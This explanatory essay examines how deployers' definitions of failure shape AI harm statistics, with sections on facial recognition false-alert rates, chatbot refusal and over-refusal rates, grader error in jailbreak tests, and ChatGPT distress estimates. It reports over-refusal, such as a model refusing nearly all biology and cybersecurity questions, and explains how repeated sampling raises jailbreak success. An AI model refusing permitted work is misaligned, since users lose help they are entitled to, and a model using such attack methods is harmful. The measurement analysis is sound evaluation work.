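# When deployers define which outcomes count as failures in AI harm statistics

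## How a harm rate is built and where a definition enters

AI harm statistics are published counts or rates of bad outcomes linked to AI systems, such as wrong decisions, crashes, false accusations and dangerous advice. Most come from deployers, the companies and public bodies that run AI systems on or for other people. For example, a social media company estimates how much rule-breaking content its users see, a driverless car operator reports crashes per mile, and a police force publishes how often its cameras flag the wrong person. Regulators, journalists and customers use these figures to judge whether a system is safe enough, often because they have no others.

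Every harm rate depends on a failure definition, the rule for which outcomes are counted. The deployer usually writes this rule, and a narrow one can exclude real harms even if all the published numbers are arithmetically correct.

### From outcome to published rate

Suppose that a hypothetical public agency uses an AI system to decide a million benefit claims in a year, and that 10,000 of the decisions wrongly leave someone short of money. The agency counts a decision as a failure only if it breaks the agency's written rules. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 do. The rest follow the rules but involve people whose circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee. Appeals and spot checks find 60% of the 5,000 failures, or 3,000. The agency blames a fifth of these on a clerk's typing error rather than the system, which leaves 2,400. It also sets a reporting threshold, counting only cases with a loss of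 at least £1,000. A quarter of the 2,400 meet it. The agency therefore publishes 600 failures in a million decisions, a rate of 0.06%, although 1% of its decisions caused harm.

As a formula:

reported count = harmful outcomes × share in category × share detected × share attributed × share above threshold

600 = 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. The order can vary in practice, and the formula leaves out harmless outcomes that someone mistakenly counts as failures.

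Two of the shares, category and threshold, are pure matters of definition. The agency sets them at a desk, and no improvement in monitoring will raise them. Detection is a matter of observation. Attribution is a mixture, since someone has to decide how large a part the system must play in a bad outcome to count as its cause. With perfect detection, and with every case correctly traced to the system, the agency in the example would still publish only 1,250 failures, an eighth of the harm. (This assumes that the cases it had overlooked were as often serious as the ones it found.)

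### Four causes of a low figure

Four agencies could publish the same 0.06% harm rate for different reasons. The first causes 600 harms and counts them all. The second causes 10,000 and defines failure broadly, but detects only 6% of them. The third causes 10,000 and detects them all, but lies and publishes 600. The fourth also causes 10,000 and detects them all, but its definition of failure covers only 600, which it reports truthfully.

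An auditor who checks the division will get 0.06% every time. She will catch the lie if she compares the published figure with the agency's internal log of failures, and the poor detection if she investigates a random sample of decisions more thoroughly than the agency did. Neither check exposes a narrow definition, because the log matches the published figure and a new sample sorted by the agency's rule gives the same rate. The missing 9,400 cases are recorded as correct decisions, so she has to re-sort the decisions by a different rule to find them. Statistical corrections for imperfect detection don't account for these cases, because such corrections also use the agency's definition.

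Santoro (2026) writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or deployment may have doubled. A change of definition can also shift the count, since a deployer that raises its reporting threshold can halve its reported failures without changing the system.

### Rule-based errors, outcome-based errors and construct validity

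The agency in the example counted rule-based errors, meaning outcomes that break the deployer's own policy. Its claimants suffered outcome-based errors, meaning outcomes that harm or wrong someone, whether or not they break the policy. The two groups overlap, but some decisions break a rule without hurting anyone, and a decision that follows every rule can still leave a family without rent. Rule-based errors are much easier to count. A grader (the person or model that sorts the cases) needs only the policy and the file, and two graders will often agree. For outcome-based errors, the grader has to find out what happened to the person afterwards and judge whether it was wrong, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. So a deployer may have an honest reason to prefer the rule-based count. But it misleads readers if it publishes that count under a name such as "error rate" or "accuracy",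 which they take to cover outcomes.

In the social sciences, construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the idea to computational systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something that cannot be observed directly, such as teacher quality, and its operationalization is the procedure that turns it into a number. "Failure" is a construct, and a definition of failure is part of its operationalization.

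Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in search rankings, partly restates these as plain questions. Three components are especially useful here. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct. Convergent validity concerns whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity concerns what else the measure picks up. Reliability, a separate property, concerns whether repeated measurement gives stable scores. An agency that applies the same narrow rule the same way every year has a very reliable statistic that may still be invalid.

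*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), in a discussion of AI models used as judges, defines measurement error as the gap between the observed score and the concept it is meant to represent. Random error tends to average out as cases accumulate, but a narrow definition produces systematic error, which stays the same size however many cases the agency reviews.

### The denominator: live facial recognition in London

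A rate depends on both the count and the denominator, which is the total by which the deployer divides the count. The example of London's Metropolitan Police shows how much the denominator can matter.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition works. Cameras film people passing through a public place. Software turns each face into a set of numerical values, compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and computes a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the software raises an alert. Trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether to act. If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the person's biometric data.

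The failure definition comes from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Its *Terminology* (2022) classes an alert as false if the operator decides that the two images show different people, and as a "confirmed" false alert if officers discover this after approaching the person. The false alert rate is the number of people who wrongly trigger an alert divided by the number who walk through the zone the cameras cover. The College's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends keeping this rate at or below 0.1%, or one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, in most situations.

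By this measure the Metropolitan Police does very well. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes the force's latest annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000.

An officer looking at an alert needs a different number, the share of alerts that are false. The force's statement doesn't give the total number of alerts, but it reports 962 arrests from the same deployments. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. The local news site South West Londoner, working from deployment records, puts the share at 0.56% for 2025, or roughly one alert in 180. That is well over a thousand times the rate per face, but the Metropolitan Police's system now seldom flags the wrong person by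 either measure.

In other deployments, the choice of denominator reverses the conclusion. In early 2020, the Metropolitan Police's cameras at Oxford Circus raised eight alerts, of which one was correct, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. The seven false alerts amounted to 0.08% of the 8,600 faces scanned, which is within the College's later limit, but seven in eight alerts were wrong. In a trial at London stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

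| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Per face scanned | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Oxford Circus, early 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | about 0.56% (2025 records) |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The railway trial and the Metropolitan Police's year look identical when measured per face, but the police made 962 arrests in that year as a result of the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces by September 2026, at a cost of £320,000, and had led directly to no arrests. A single alert is far too few for a stable percentage, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about the software. It does show that the rate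 per face is a poor guide to whether alerts are worth acting on.

The share of alerts that are false has its own weakness, because it depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. Take a system that correctly flags 90% of watchlisted people and wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000, the figures the College uses in its examples. If 10,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the watchlist, the system raises 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so just over half are false. If 100 of the 10,000 are on the watchlist, the same system raises 90 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so the false share drops to 10%. In terms of construct validity, the share reflects the number of wanted people who walk past as well as the software's accuracy. If a force publishes both the rate per face and the share of alerts, with the counts, passers-by can use the first to judge their risk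 of a false alert, and anyone deciding how far to trust an alert can use the second.

#### Who decides that an alert was false

The argument over denominators goes back to the force's early trials. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Johanna Morley, a Metropolitan Police technologist, said the system gave a false alert only 0.1% of the time, while an independent review had found it "81% inaccurate". For that review, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) of the University of Essex observed six deployments in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible after looking at the images. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four, mostly in crowds. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right.

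Eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verified as correct, and the 81% is the remainder. The police's critics had also made a definitional choice, which raised the figure by counting as wrong the 20 matches that nobody verified. A footnote in the review warns against reading it this way. Only 14 of the 42 matches, a third, were verifiably wrong. Among the people whom officers actually stopped, it was 14 of 22, or 64%.

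Unverified cases can also push the rate down. Big Brother Watch counted 150 false matches out of 175 since 2016, which is 85.7%, though it published the figure as 84.7%. The group also said that the force had sometimes recorded a match as true although officers never stopped the person. The College's terminology allows this, since a "true alert" requires only a decision that the two images show the same person. The counts don't show how many of the 25 "true" matches were correct.

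The recent figures raise a similar doubt, though there is no proof of a problem. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the supplier's software against 10,000 reference images and found that it falsely matched one person in 6,000, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. At that rate, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts instead of 10. A stricter alert threshold or smaller watchlists could well explain the gap, but so could the way officers classify doubtful alerts. Someone outside the force would have to check individual alerts to distinguish between these explanations.

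#### What neither rate includes

Both rates leave out missed matches, the people on the watchlist who walk past without triggering an alert. The force cannot count them in ordinary use, because it does not know who they are. The College's solution is to "seed" the crowd with police officers or staff whose faces are on a special watchlist and count how many the system catches. DIGIT reported a police figure of 70% for the early system, which implies that it missed three in ten wanted people. If a force raises the similarity score needed for an alert, it will get fewer false alerts but more missed matches, and the false alert rate will show only the improvement.

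Correct matches can also go wrong. Fussey and Murray found that officers sometimes stopped people because of outdated watchlist entries for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers arrested these people instead for lesser offences for which they turned out to be wanted. Such a stop counts as a success for the software because the face belonged to the person on the list, but it may still be an outcome-based error if that person should not have been on the list.

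The count also depends on how severe an outcome must be to qualify as a failure. Of the 10 people in the annual figures, officers spoke to six, each for under five minutes, and arrested none. The count is 10 if failure means a false alert, six if it means a needless stop, and zero if it means a wrongful arrest. The BBC used the zero in its headline, *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. A count of wrongful arrests leaves out stops that can still be serious, such as that of Shaun Thompson, a community worker. In February 2024, before the reporting year began, the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court judgment, officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints.

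A single average also does not show who bears the errors. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black. The BBC noted that the force, in its annual report, called the sample very small and said any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but whether eight is surprising depends on another denominator, the number of black people among those scanned. If half of the passers-by were black, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance about once in 18 times. If a fifth were, it would happen less than once in 10,000. The force's statement does not include this breakdown, which a test for bias would need. The system deletes the biometric data of everyone it does not match and blurs their faces on the officers' screens, which is good for privacy but makes the breakdown hard to produce.

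### The case for letting deployers define failure

Someone has to choose the total by which harms are divided, and that choice changes the rate. Santoro gives the example of AI in hospitals, where one could divide adverse outcomes by the number of model outputs, clinical decisions in which a doctor responded to a recommendation, or patient visits during which an AI system was running. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs that no clinician ever sees, so dividing by outputs would make almost any system look safe. Decisions in which a doctor responded to a recommendation are closest to the point where AI affects care, but most hospital record systems do not yet log them.

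Deployers have a legitimate claim to define which outcomes count as failures, because they know which events their systems record, where the systems break, and what an ordinary case looks like. The College of Policing points out that large laboratory tests are only a starting point, and that a police force usually learns something by measuring its own system on realistic data. Only the force can readily place its own staff in a crowd to test the system. An outsider without this knowledge may write a definition that nobody can apply, or one that counts trivial faults together with grave ones.

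The Metropolitan Police took its denominator from an existing definition rather than inventing one that would flatter it. The College published that definition, the National Police Chiefs' Council approved it for use across England and Wales, and the method follows an international standard. But both bodies belong to policing, and the force chose to announce the rate per face without the number of alerts. The force's knowledge of the system is a good reason to let it collect the data and help write the definition. It is a much weaker reason to let the force decide alone which outcomes count, because that decision also depends on what people like Thompson are owed, and the force has no special expertise on that question.

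## Refusal rates: deciding which model answers count as failures

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests how the model answers dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines. Some developers instead publish a safe-response rate, which also counts answers that offer some help but nothing dangerous. Both rates appear in system cards (some companies call them model cards), where developers describe a new model and its test results.

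The developer controls almost every step in producing a refusal rate. It writes a policy on what the model must not help with, chooses the test prompts, sets the categories for the answers, and picks the grader, which is often another AI model. The policy limits what the test covers. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a test of the model's willingness to help with serious crimes "prohibited by our safety policy". If the policy permits a harmful request, the test excludes it, and helping with it doesn't count as a failure.

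The policy also affects how answers are graded. OpenAI scores answers with a model it calls an autograder, and one of its two main metrics, "not_unsafe", checks that the answer contained nothing unsafe. The company has also released grading models that sort text by whatever policy the user supplies, and it reports their accuracy in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). A developer using such a grader can change a model's failure rate by editing the policy, even if the model gives the same answers.

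### Three failure rates from the same answers

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 700 and gives safe partial answers to 150, for example by explaining why a chemical is dangerous but not how to make it. It answers another 100 with a warning but still provides content that someone could use to do harm. It complies fully with the remaining 50.

| What counts as a failure | Answers counted | Failure rate |
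|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 50 | 5% |
| Any usable harmful content | 50 + 100 = 150 | 15% |
| Anything but a refusal | 50 + 100 + 150 = 300 | 30% |

The 5% figure leaves out 100 answers that would be just as useful to a criminal, who can ignore the warning. The 30% figure includes 150 answers that would not help a criminal, but graders will rarely disagree about it because a refusal is easy to recognize. The 15% figure comes closest to measuring danger, but the grader has to know enough about chemistry or fraud to judge whether an answer is usable.

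A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero under all three definitions. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Suppose the tester sends 1,000 harmless requests, and the model answers 920 properly, refuses 20, and evades 60. If someone asks about the safe dose of a common painkiller, an evasive answer might tell them to see a doctor without giving the dose. The over-refusal rate is 2% if only outright refusals count and 8% if evasions count too.

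For *XSTest* (2023), an early public test, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They sorted the models' answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, so readers could decide whether a partial refusal was a failure.

The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 harmless requests are everyday ones and 50 sound alarming, like a nurse's question about lethal doses. If all 20 refusals fall among those 50, the refusal rate is 2% overall but 40% for questions like the nurse's. The harmless prompts in XSTest all sound alarming. So do those in its much larger successor, *OR-Bench* (2024), for which Cui and colleagues had language models write and check some 80,000 prompts. They found that models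 that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so neither rate means much without the other.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

The three companies' reports from the second half of 2026 all cover both sides of this trade-off, but with different measures.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests that the model responds to harmlessly. It reports over-refusal separately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the model rarely over-refused, but its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

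OpenAI states that its GPT-6 Astra model, also from September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in "safely completing unsafe requests" and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. For cybersecurity, however, OpenAI reports a plain refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of Astra's answers to the other 8.5% may have been safe, so its failure rate was at most 8.5% if every refusal was genuine. That rate also applies to deliberately difficult prompts, which ordinary users seldom send.

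Judging by their names, Anthropic's measure and OpenAI's "safely completing" measure would both give the model in the example about 85%, because 850 of its 1,000 answers contained nothing usable. Its plain refusal rate would be 70%. A reader who found one figure in each of two system cards could easily conclude that the model with the higher figure was safer.

Google publishes safety results as differences between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August, gives a change of +1.17 percentage points in text safety compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, on a scale where lower is better. Violations could have more than doubled, from 1% to 2.17%, or risen only slightly, from 20% to 21.17%. Google summarizes the two models as performing similarly, with few unjustified refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February, gives a change in text safety of +0.10%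 with the label "non-egregious", so Google judged the severity of the failures as well as counting them. According to both cards, the evaluations were automated.

| Model | Measure for harmful requests | Measure for harmless requests | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal | Claude Opus 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safe completion; refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks | Unnecessary refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol |
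| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change in violations of safety policies | Unjustified refusals | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

These comparisons all measure a company's new model against one of its older ones. They can show whether the company is improving by its own standards, but readers cannot use them to rank the companies, because each company uses different prompts and a different policy.

Even within one company, one rate can improve while the other worsens. In tests of cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs software, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but over-refused more often. In Anthropic's tests of agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer), Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious requests least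 often. A developer could present either model as an improvement by publishing only one of the two rates.

#### Which version of the model is tested

Anthropic ran those agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the results may overstate how often the released product helps with malicious requests. A model's failure rate also depends on how people reach it. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation, than through the bare programming interface that other businesses use.

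The difference is greatest where a company adds separate filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. A refusal rate measured in those two fields on one would not hold for the other.

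Two accurate accounts of over-refusal can differ widely, as they did for an earlier version, Fable 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the model also refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. These findings do not conflict with Anthropic's statement, which was about other kinds of prompt, but a biologist who relied on that statement would have been badly misled about what to expect.

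The testers also had to decide what counted as a refusal. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, the system could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam also compared models on only the "untouched" tasks, which had no fallback. This last method isolates Fable 5's own ability, but it removes the tasks on which users were refused from the denominator.

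Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% measures the fall in blocks, not in over-refusal. Calculating the fall in over-refusal would require knowing how many of the old and new blocks affected harmless requests, and a virologist and Anthropic might well disagree about which requests are harmless.

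### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Counting refusals works badly when a model's decision depends on how the user words the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Graders who judge only the apparent intent of each request could mark both responses as correct, even though the first would count as a failure if they judged its content.

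The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 by the second approach. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 but *h* = 0.1 and get 0.1, while a safe general overview with *h* = 0.6 would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

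Others had already tried to score the content of answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues gave refusals a score of zero and scored all other answers by how specific and convincing they were. They found that many earlier graders had exaggerated the success of jailbreaks by counting answers too vague or confused to be useful.

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generating four answers to each. A grading model marked every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy for that type of content. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Each model's helpfulness average covers only its own safe answers, so the two averages are based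 on somewhat different sets of prompts.

In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, switching from scoring refusals to scoring content would turn the 150 safe partial answers from failures into successes, so the failure rate would fall from 30% to 15% with no change in the model. The switch can also raise the rate, because dangerous answers to innocent-sounding requests start to count as failures. A graph that spans the switch therefore mixes changes in the model with changes in the scoring. Recalculating the old figures under the new definition, known as restatement, solves this problem. Yuan and colleagues did the equivalent by grading the answers of both o3 and GPT-5 by content.

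#### When the policy changes too

OpenAI also rewrote the policy itself. Its rule on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would make the harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of common car theft methods is now acceptable, although the model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

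This is a sensible change, since such an overview has some use for a car owner but little for a thief. But the same answer could count as a failure under the old policy and a success under the new one. The same problem can arise with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which OpenAI rewrote in October 2026. If the graders follow the new text, scores from before the change can't be compared with later ones unless someone regrades the old answers.

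Grading a model against the policy it was trained on poses a further difficulty. The test counts only breaches of the policy's rules as errors, so a high score shows that the model has learned the policy.

Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this with two measures that did not use the policy. For one, they recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. Three to five reviewers made each comparison. Even without the rules, they judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, the improvement was small, from 87% with the old method to 90% with the new. These percentages also depend on a definition, since reviewers used a four-point scale and the researchers counted "borderline safe" as safe.

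For the other measure, severity, a grading model without access to the policy rated how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 biology prompts, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is good evidence that GPT-5's failures were milder. But the percentages can't be used to find gaps in the policy, because they cover only answers that the policy-based grader had already marked unsafe.

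### Whether rates from different tests can be compared

An attack success rate is roughly the reverse of a refusal rate. Testers try to make a model produce forbidden content and report how often they succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often use these rates to call one model safer than another when the evidence does not support that conclusion. A fair comparison requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

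Many comparisons fail the first condition because they allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. For the first, the testers generated 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single answer. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is

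1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The effect is large even with a few attempts. If failures were independent, a model that fails on 5% of answers would fail at least once in four tries on about 19% of requests. The failure rate per answer is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent user will get what they want.

Comparisons between types of harm have a similar weakness. If a model fails more often on drugs than on hate speech, the drug prompts may have been harder to handle safely. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask, because the rates then describe how the model behaves in actual use.

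#### The grader's mistakes

Even when two models get identical prompts and the same grader, the grader may make different mistakes on each. The rate that a test will report, on average, is

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of answers that are actually harmful, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

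Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both produce harmful answers half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. Out of 100 answers from the first model, the grader flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 46%. For the second model it flags 45 and 15, for a measured rate of 60%. The grader makes 20 mistakes in each case, but most are missed harms with the first model and false alarms with the second.

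If testers know *t* and *f* for each model, they can work backwards to the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the first model this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for the second it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. To estimate *t* and *f*, someone has to check a sample of answers from each model by hand, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do. If the person checking uses too narrow a definition of harm, the corrected rate will be too low.

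This problem especially affects small differences between models. Suppose Gemini 3.7 Flash and its predecessor are equally safe and rarely break the rules. If the new model's style led the grader to mistakenly flag an extra 1.2% of its harmless answers, those errors alone would produce a change of about 1.17 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers of the model card cannot rule it out.

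#### How much graders disagree

Chouldechova and colleagues collected several cases in which the choice of grader changed the result. In one, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two Claude models with the same attack and graded the answers twice, once with fixed rules and once with a ChatGPT model.

| Grader | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT model | 64% | 36% |

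Haiku is clearly safer than Sonnet according to the first grader but clearly more dangerous according to the second. Sonnet's rate hardly changed, so the reversal comes almost entirely from how the graders treated Haiku's answers.

Mei and colleagues compared a grader that searches for set phrases with BABYBLUE, their own newer method. For the same type of attack, the phrase search gave a success rate of zero for every model, while BABYBLUE gave rates of up to 43% even for OpenAI's GPT models. Graders also often misread one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, and a model used as a grader may favour its own output.

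Yuan and colleagues found that their human reviewers and their grading model agreed on which of two models was safer. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the graders agreed on individual answers. Two graders who each flag 10% of answers will produce identical rates even if they never flag the same one. Measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often graders put the same case in the same category, would reveal such disagreement.

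### The case for private tests

Developers can reply that their internal policies are more detailed than public test sets, and that public tests go stale. There is good evidence for the first point. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 public "harmful" prompts that other researchers had based on AI companies' usage policies. Complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly breach OpenAI's policy. Another seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could or would do something forbidden, without asking it to. The prompts on adult content included a request for tips on using dating apps.

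The creators of this set reported an attack success rate of over 80% for political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Many of the answers they counted as failures were probably acceptable answers to acceptable questions. Outsiders can get definitions wrong too, and here their mistake made the models look worse. The count of one in ten is also a judgement, made by researchers at Microsoft, a company that sells AI products, but they published the policy text and their reasoning, so others can check it.

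The second point is also fair, because once a test is public, its prompts can end up in a new model's training data, and the model may then do well without being any safer. Tests also become too easy. OpenAI says it added a second, harder set of "challenge" prompts to its standard evaluation to measure further progress. Good results on any fixed set of prompts have limits, as OpenAI acknowledged when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It added to the section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

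These are good reasons to keep prompts secret and replace them regularly, but a developer can still disclose other parts of the test. When it introduces harder prompts, it can also run the old model on them, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity jailbreaks. It can publish the policy the graders used and their error rates for each model without revealing any prompts. With a shared hazard taxonomy such as AILuminate's, different companies could test for the same list of harms.

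The easiest improvement would be for the company to publish the number of answers in each category. With the counts from the example (700 refusals, 150 safe partial answers, 100 harmful answers with a warning and 50 cases of full compliance), a reader could calculate all three failure rates and choose the one that suits her purpose. She would still have to trust that the grader sorted the answers correctly, but someone outside the company could check this by regrading a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

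## Estimates of how often chatbot users are harmed

A refusal test uses prompts that a tester wrote or selected, so it can't show how many people turn to a chatbot in distress, or what happens to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems in a given week. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted those shares into numbers of people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

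| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to nearly 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

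### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI counted warning signs in conversations and did not report what happened to users afterwards, so none of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. The 1.2 million includes anyone who describes a suicide plan, gets a good answer and calls a helpline. The figures may leave out someone whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, if the messages read like ordinary excitement about an invention. Outcomes are hard to study because tracking users' health would intrude on their privacy. Before the October post, OpenAI had already cited the privacy of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

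OpenAI also chose the categories. It started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, and the clinicians it consulted agreed. It covered the most acute depression in its work on suicide. The three groups therefore leave out severely depressed users who never mention suicide, and they also leave out users who follow dangerous medical advice.

The suicide row uses two definitions. The share of users covers only "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A user who only hints that life is not worth living could add to the share of messages but not to the share of users. OpenAI does not report the share of users who meet the broader definition.

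### How far the estimates could move

OpenAI's software found the conversations. The company says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000. If a tool caught all of these messages but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, about half of its flags would be false. OpenAI does not publish its tools' error rates or say whether it adjusted the estimates for them.

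The following table shows how the number of people would change under some simple, illustrative assumptions. Each row starts from the published figure.

| Assumption | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate is right | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Half of the people counted are false alarms | 280,000 | 600,000 |
| Detection misses half of the real cases | 1.1 million | 2.4 million |
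| A wider category covers twice as many people | 1.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Wider category, and detection misses half | 2.2 million | 4.8 million |

The highest estimate for suicide is eight times the lowest, although each assumption changes the estimate by only a factor of two. OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its categories and methods developed.

The choice of a week as the period matters even more, because OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week is consistent with very different yearly totals. If the same people show signs every week, the total for the year is still 1.2 million. If each person shows signs in only four weeks of the year, the year's 62 million person-weeks come from about 15.6 million people, or 2% of users.

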